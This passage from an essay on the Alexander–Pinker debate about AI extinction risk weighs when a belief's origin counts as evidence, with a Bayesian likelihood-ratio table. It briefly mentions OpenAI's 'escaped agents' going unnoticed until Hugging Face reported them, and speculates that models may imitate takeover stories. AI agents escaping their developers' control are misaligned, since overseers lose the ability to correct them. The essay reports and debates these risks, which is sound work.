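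Alexander also mentioned a 2017 parody by Ben Garfinkel and others, which claimed to prove that no machine could ever be bigger than a human, because a thing can be long but thin, or wide but hollow. The conclusion is false, since a cruise ship is bigger than a person. To make the point more seriously, he cited a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in which a single factor explained about 80% of the differences between AI systems' scores on a wide range of tests. That is good evidence that the abilities improve together. Part of the reason may be that developers give each new system more data and computing power, which would raise all the scores at once even if the abilities had little else in common.

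Alexander has the stronger argument in this exchange, but many sceptics already accept the point at issue. The sceptical forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's project expected AI to surpass people at most mental work this century and still thought extinction very unlikely. Pinker's objection about dominance matters more, because an AI could be far more capable than people without wanting to take control of anything. Answering it requires both the argument that power helps with almost any goal and evidence about what trained systems pursue.

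In his second reply, on 23 November, Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three, and calls such estimates "moods with decimal points". Robbins (2026) quotes the phrase with approval in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*. After the forecasting tournament, Alexander had come close to saying the same about his own figure. They disagree about whether expressing a mood as a number is better than expressing it in words.

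Robbins's piece is a satire in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, but it includes a useful list of what the two men agree on. Both think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. Pinker continued the argument on a podcast on 27 November, the day Robbins published the piece. Shermer (2026) introduces the podcast in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* by asking whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power.

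Pinker is also hard to fit into several explanations of the overlap. He calls himself a rationalist and supports effective altruism, "at least in their original, lower-case versions", and he approves of bets. So he shares many of the movements' values and much of their style of reasoning, but not their fear. He does not share their trust in long chains of assumptions, and he has never been a member.

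### When does a belief's origin count against it?

The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while daydreaming about a snake biting its own tail. Rejecting the structure for that reason would be a genetic fallacy, because chemists have since tested it. But before those tests, the daydream gave them no reason to believe it either, because Kekulé could have had the same daydream whatever shape benzene had.

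The same idea works for groups. A group's belief is evidence for a claim only if the group was more likely to believe it in a world where it was true. In the terms of Bayes' rule, what matters is a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance that the group believes the claim if it is true ÷ chance that the group believes it if it is false

If the group would have believed the claim whether or not it was true, the likelihood ratio is 1, and its belief shouldn't change anyone else's estimate. The table gives four invented examples in which a listener starts with a 10% credence that AI is very dangerous and then hears one person's opinion.

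| What the listener hears | Chance of hearing it if AI is very dangerous | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Listener's new credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warning from someone who would have given it anyway | 90% | 90% | 1 | 10% |
| A warning from someone whom evidence persuaded | 40% | 10% | 4 | 31% |
| Reassurance from someone with money at stake | 90% | 95% | 0.95 | 9.5% |
| Reassurance from someone who follows the evidence | 20% | 80% | 0.25 | 2.7% |

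The first row shows the limit of arguments from origin. Proving that a group would have feared AI whether or not it was dangerous removes a reason to believe in the danger without giving a reason to disbelieve in it, so the listener stays at 10%. But a listener who got the 10% from that group has to go back to whatever they thought before.

Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, overlooks this limit. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, an interview with Yascha Mounk, he calls extinction from AI "a made-up risk" that exists mainly because of science fiction, and compares it to an alien landing. If films frightened everybody regardless of the facts, their fear would not be evidence either way, and AI might still be dangerous. Mounk mentions that some people think AI systems may imitate the stories of machines taking over that they are trained on. If so, science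 fiction would have helped to create the danger as well as the belief in it.

A claim's origin counts against it only if the group is more likely to believe the claim, or to say it, when it is false than when it is true. For example, one theory about the AI companies is that executives talk about extinction mainly when their products are disappointing, to make the products sound powerful. If that were true, each warning would be evidence that the technology was weak.

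In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) gives evidence against that theory and others like it. Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky in October 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed and when he had no job in the technology industry. Researchers without ties to the companies worry too, and 72% of the researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey wanted safety research to have higher priority. Some people have also risked or given up money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, risked about $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and Coxon probably gave up millions.

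Alexander's evidence is a good answer to the accusation of greed. But a sacrifice shows that someone is sincere, and sincere people can be wrong. The date of Amodei's first worries is also a problem for Alexander, because nobody in 2013 could have observed today's language models, so Amodei's belief cannot have depended on their behavior. An earlier worry is less likely to have been motivated by money, but it is also weaker evidence about the systems that exist now.

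Yudkowsky's fear has the same weakness. It dates from about 2002, so it cannot reflect the results of later experiments. It might still reflect the quality of the general argument, since a careful person is more likely to accept a sound argument than an unsound one. Hinton and Bengio had heard the danger discussed for years but became alarmed only after they saw what AI could do, so the second row of the table describes them better.

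Coxon's statement about what the people building AI believe needs the same treatment. If Anthropic attracted people who already feared AI, the fear many of its researchers feel is weak evidence about AI. The Prospect article criticizes journalists for never looking into where the claims came from and for assuming that the people who make the technology must know best. Those people do know best how their companies behave and what their systems do in tests.

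The origin of a belief matters most when people accept it on somebody's word. If anyone can check an argument, the person who made it doesn't need to be trustworthy. Critics can test whether trained systems acquire unwanted goals without knowing anything about the Extropians' mailing list. Singal recounts in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that OpenAI noticed nothing wrong with its escaped agents until Hugging Face told it, and nobody has to trust a rationalist to learn that.

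### Sceptics with money or office at stake

The Trump administration wants America to dominate AI, and an official who said publicly that the technology might kill everyone would undermine that policy. Such officials would probably play down the danger whether or not it was real, so their reassurance belongs in the third row of the table, with that of investors such as Andreessen and Sacks. It should lower a listener's credence in the danger by about half a percentage point. The slogan about Americanism should not lower it at all, because it contains no reassurance.

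Some people who play down the worry also have a financial interest in doing so, which doesn't make them wrong. Alexander points out that Yann LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth about $3 billion. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, gave money to Leading the Future, a political fund that backs candidates friendly to the AI industry, and then withdrew from a second donation of $25 million, according to a New York Times report on Shapira's list. The founders of Mechanize would have to close their company if they came to agree with their critics. But LeCun was building neural networks long before he had a company to protect, just as Amodei worried about AI before he had one, and LeCun's technical objections can be checked as readily as Carlsmith's premises.

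The motives of the executives who called for a slowdown are harder to judge. A slowdown could preserve the leading company's advantage, so Amodei's essay could be partly self-interested. But it would hurt that company's closest rivals, and several of them agreed with him. Their agreement is somewhat better evidence of real concern than a warning from the leader alone, although they could all gain if new rules kept smaller competitors out.

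Pinker has no obvious money at stake in AI, but his reputation is at stake. He had argued in a successful book that people exaggerate this kind of danger, and Alexander's quotations suggest that Pinker then doubted each new generation of language models. Listeners learn little about the next model from someone who doubts every one. Alexander has a reputation at stake on the other side, because he helped write "AI 2027".

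The concessions both men have made are more informative, because each had a reason to keep quiet. Pinker admitted that he had underestimated language models, which went against what he had published. Alexander lowered his estimate of the risk after the superforecasters disagreed with him, although many of his readers and friends share his fear.
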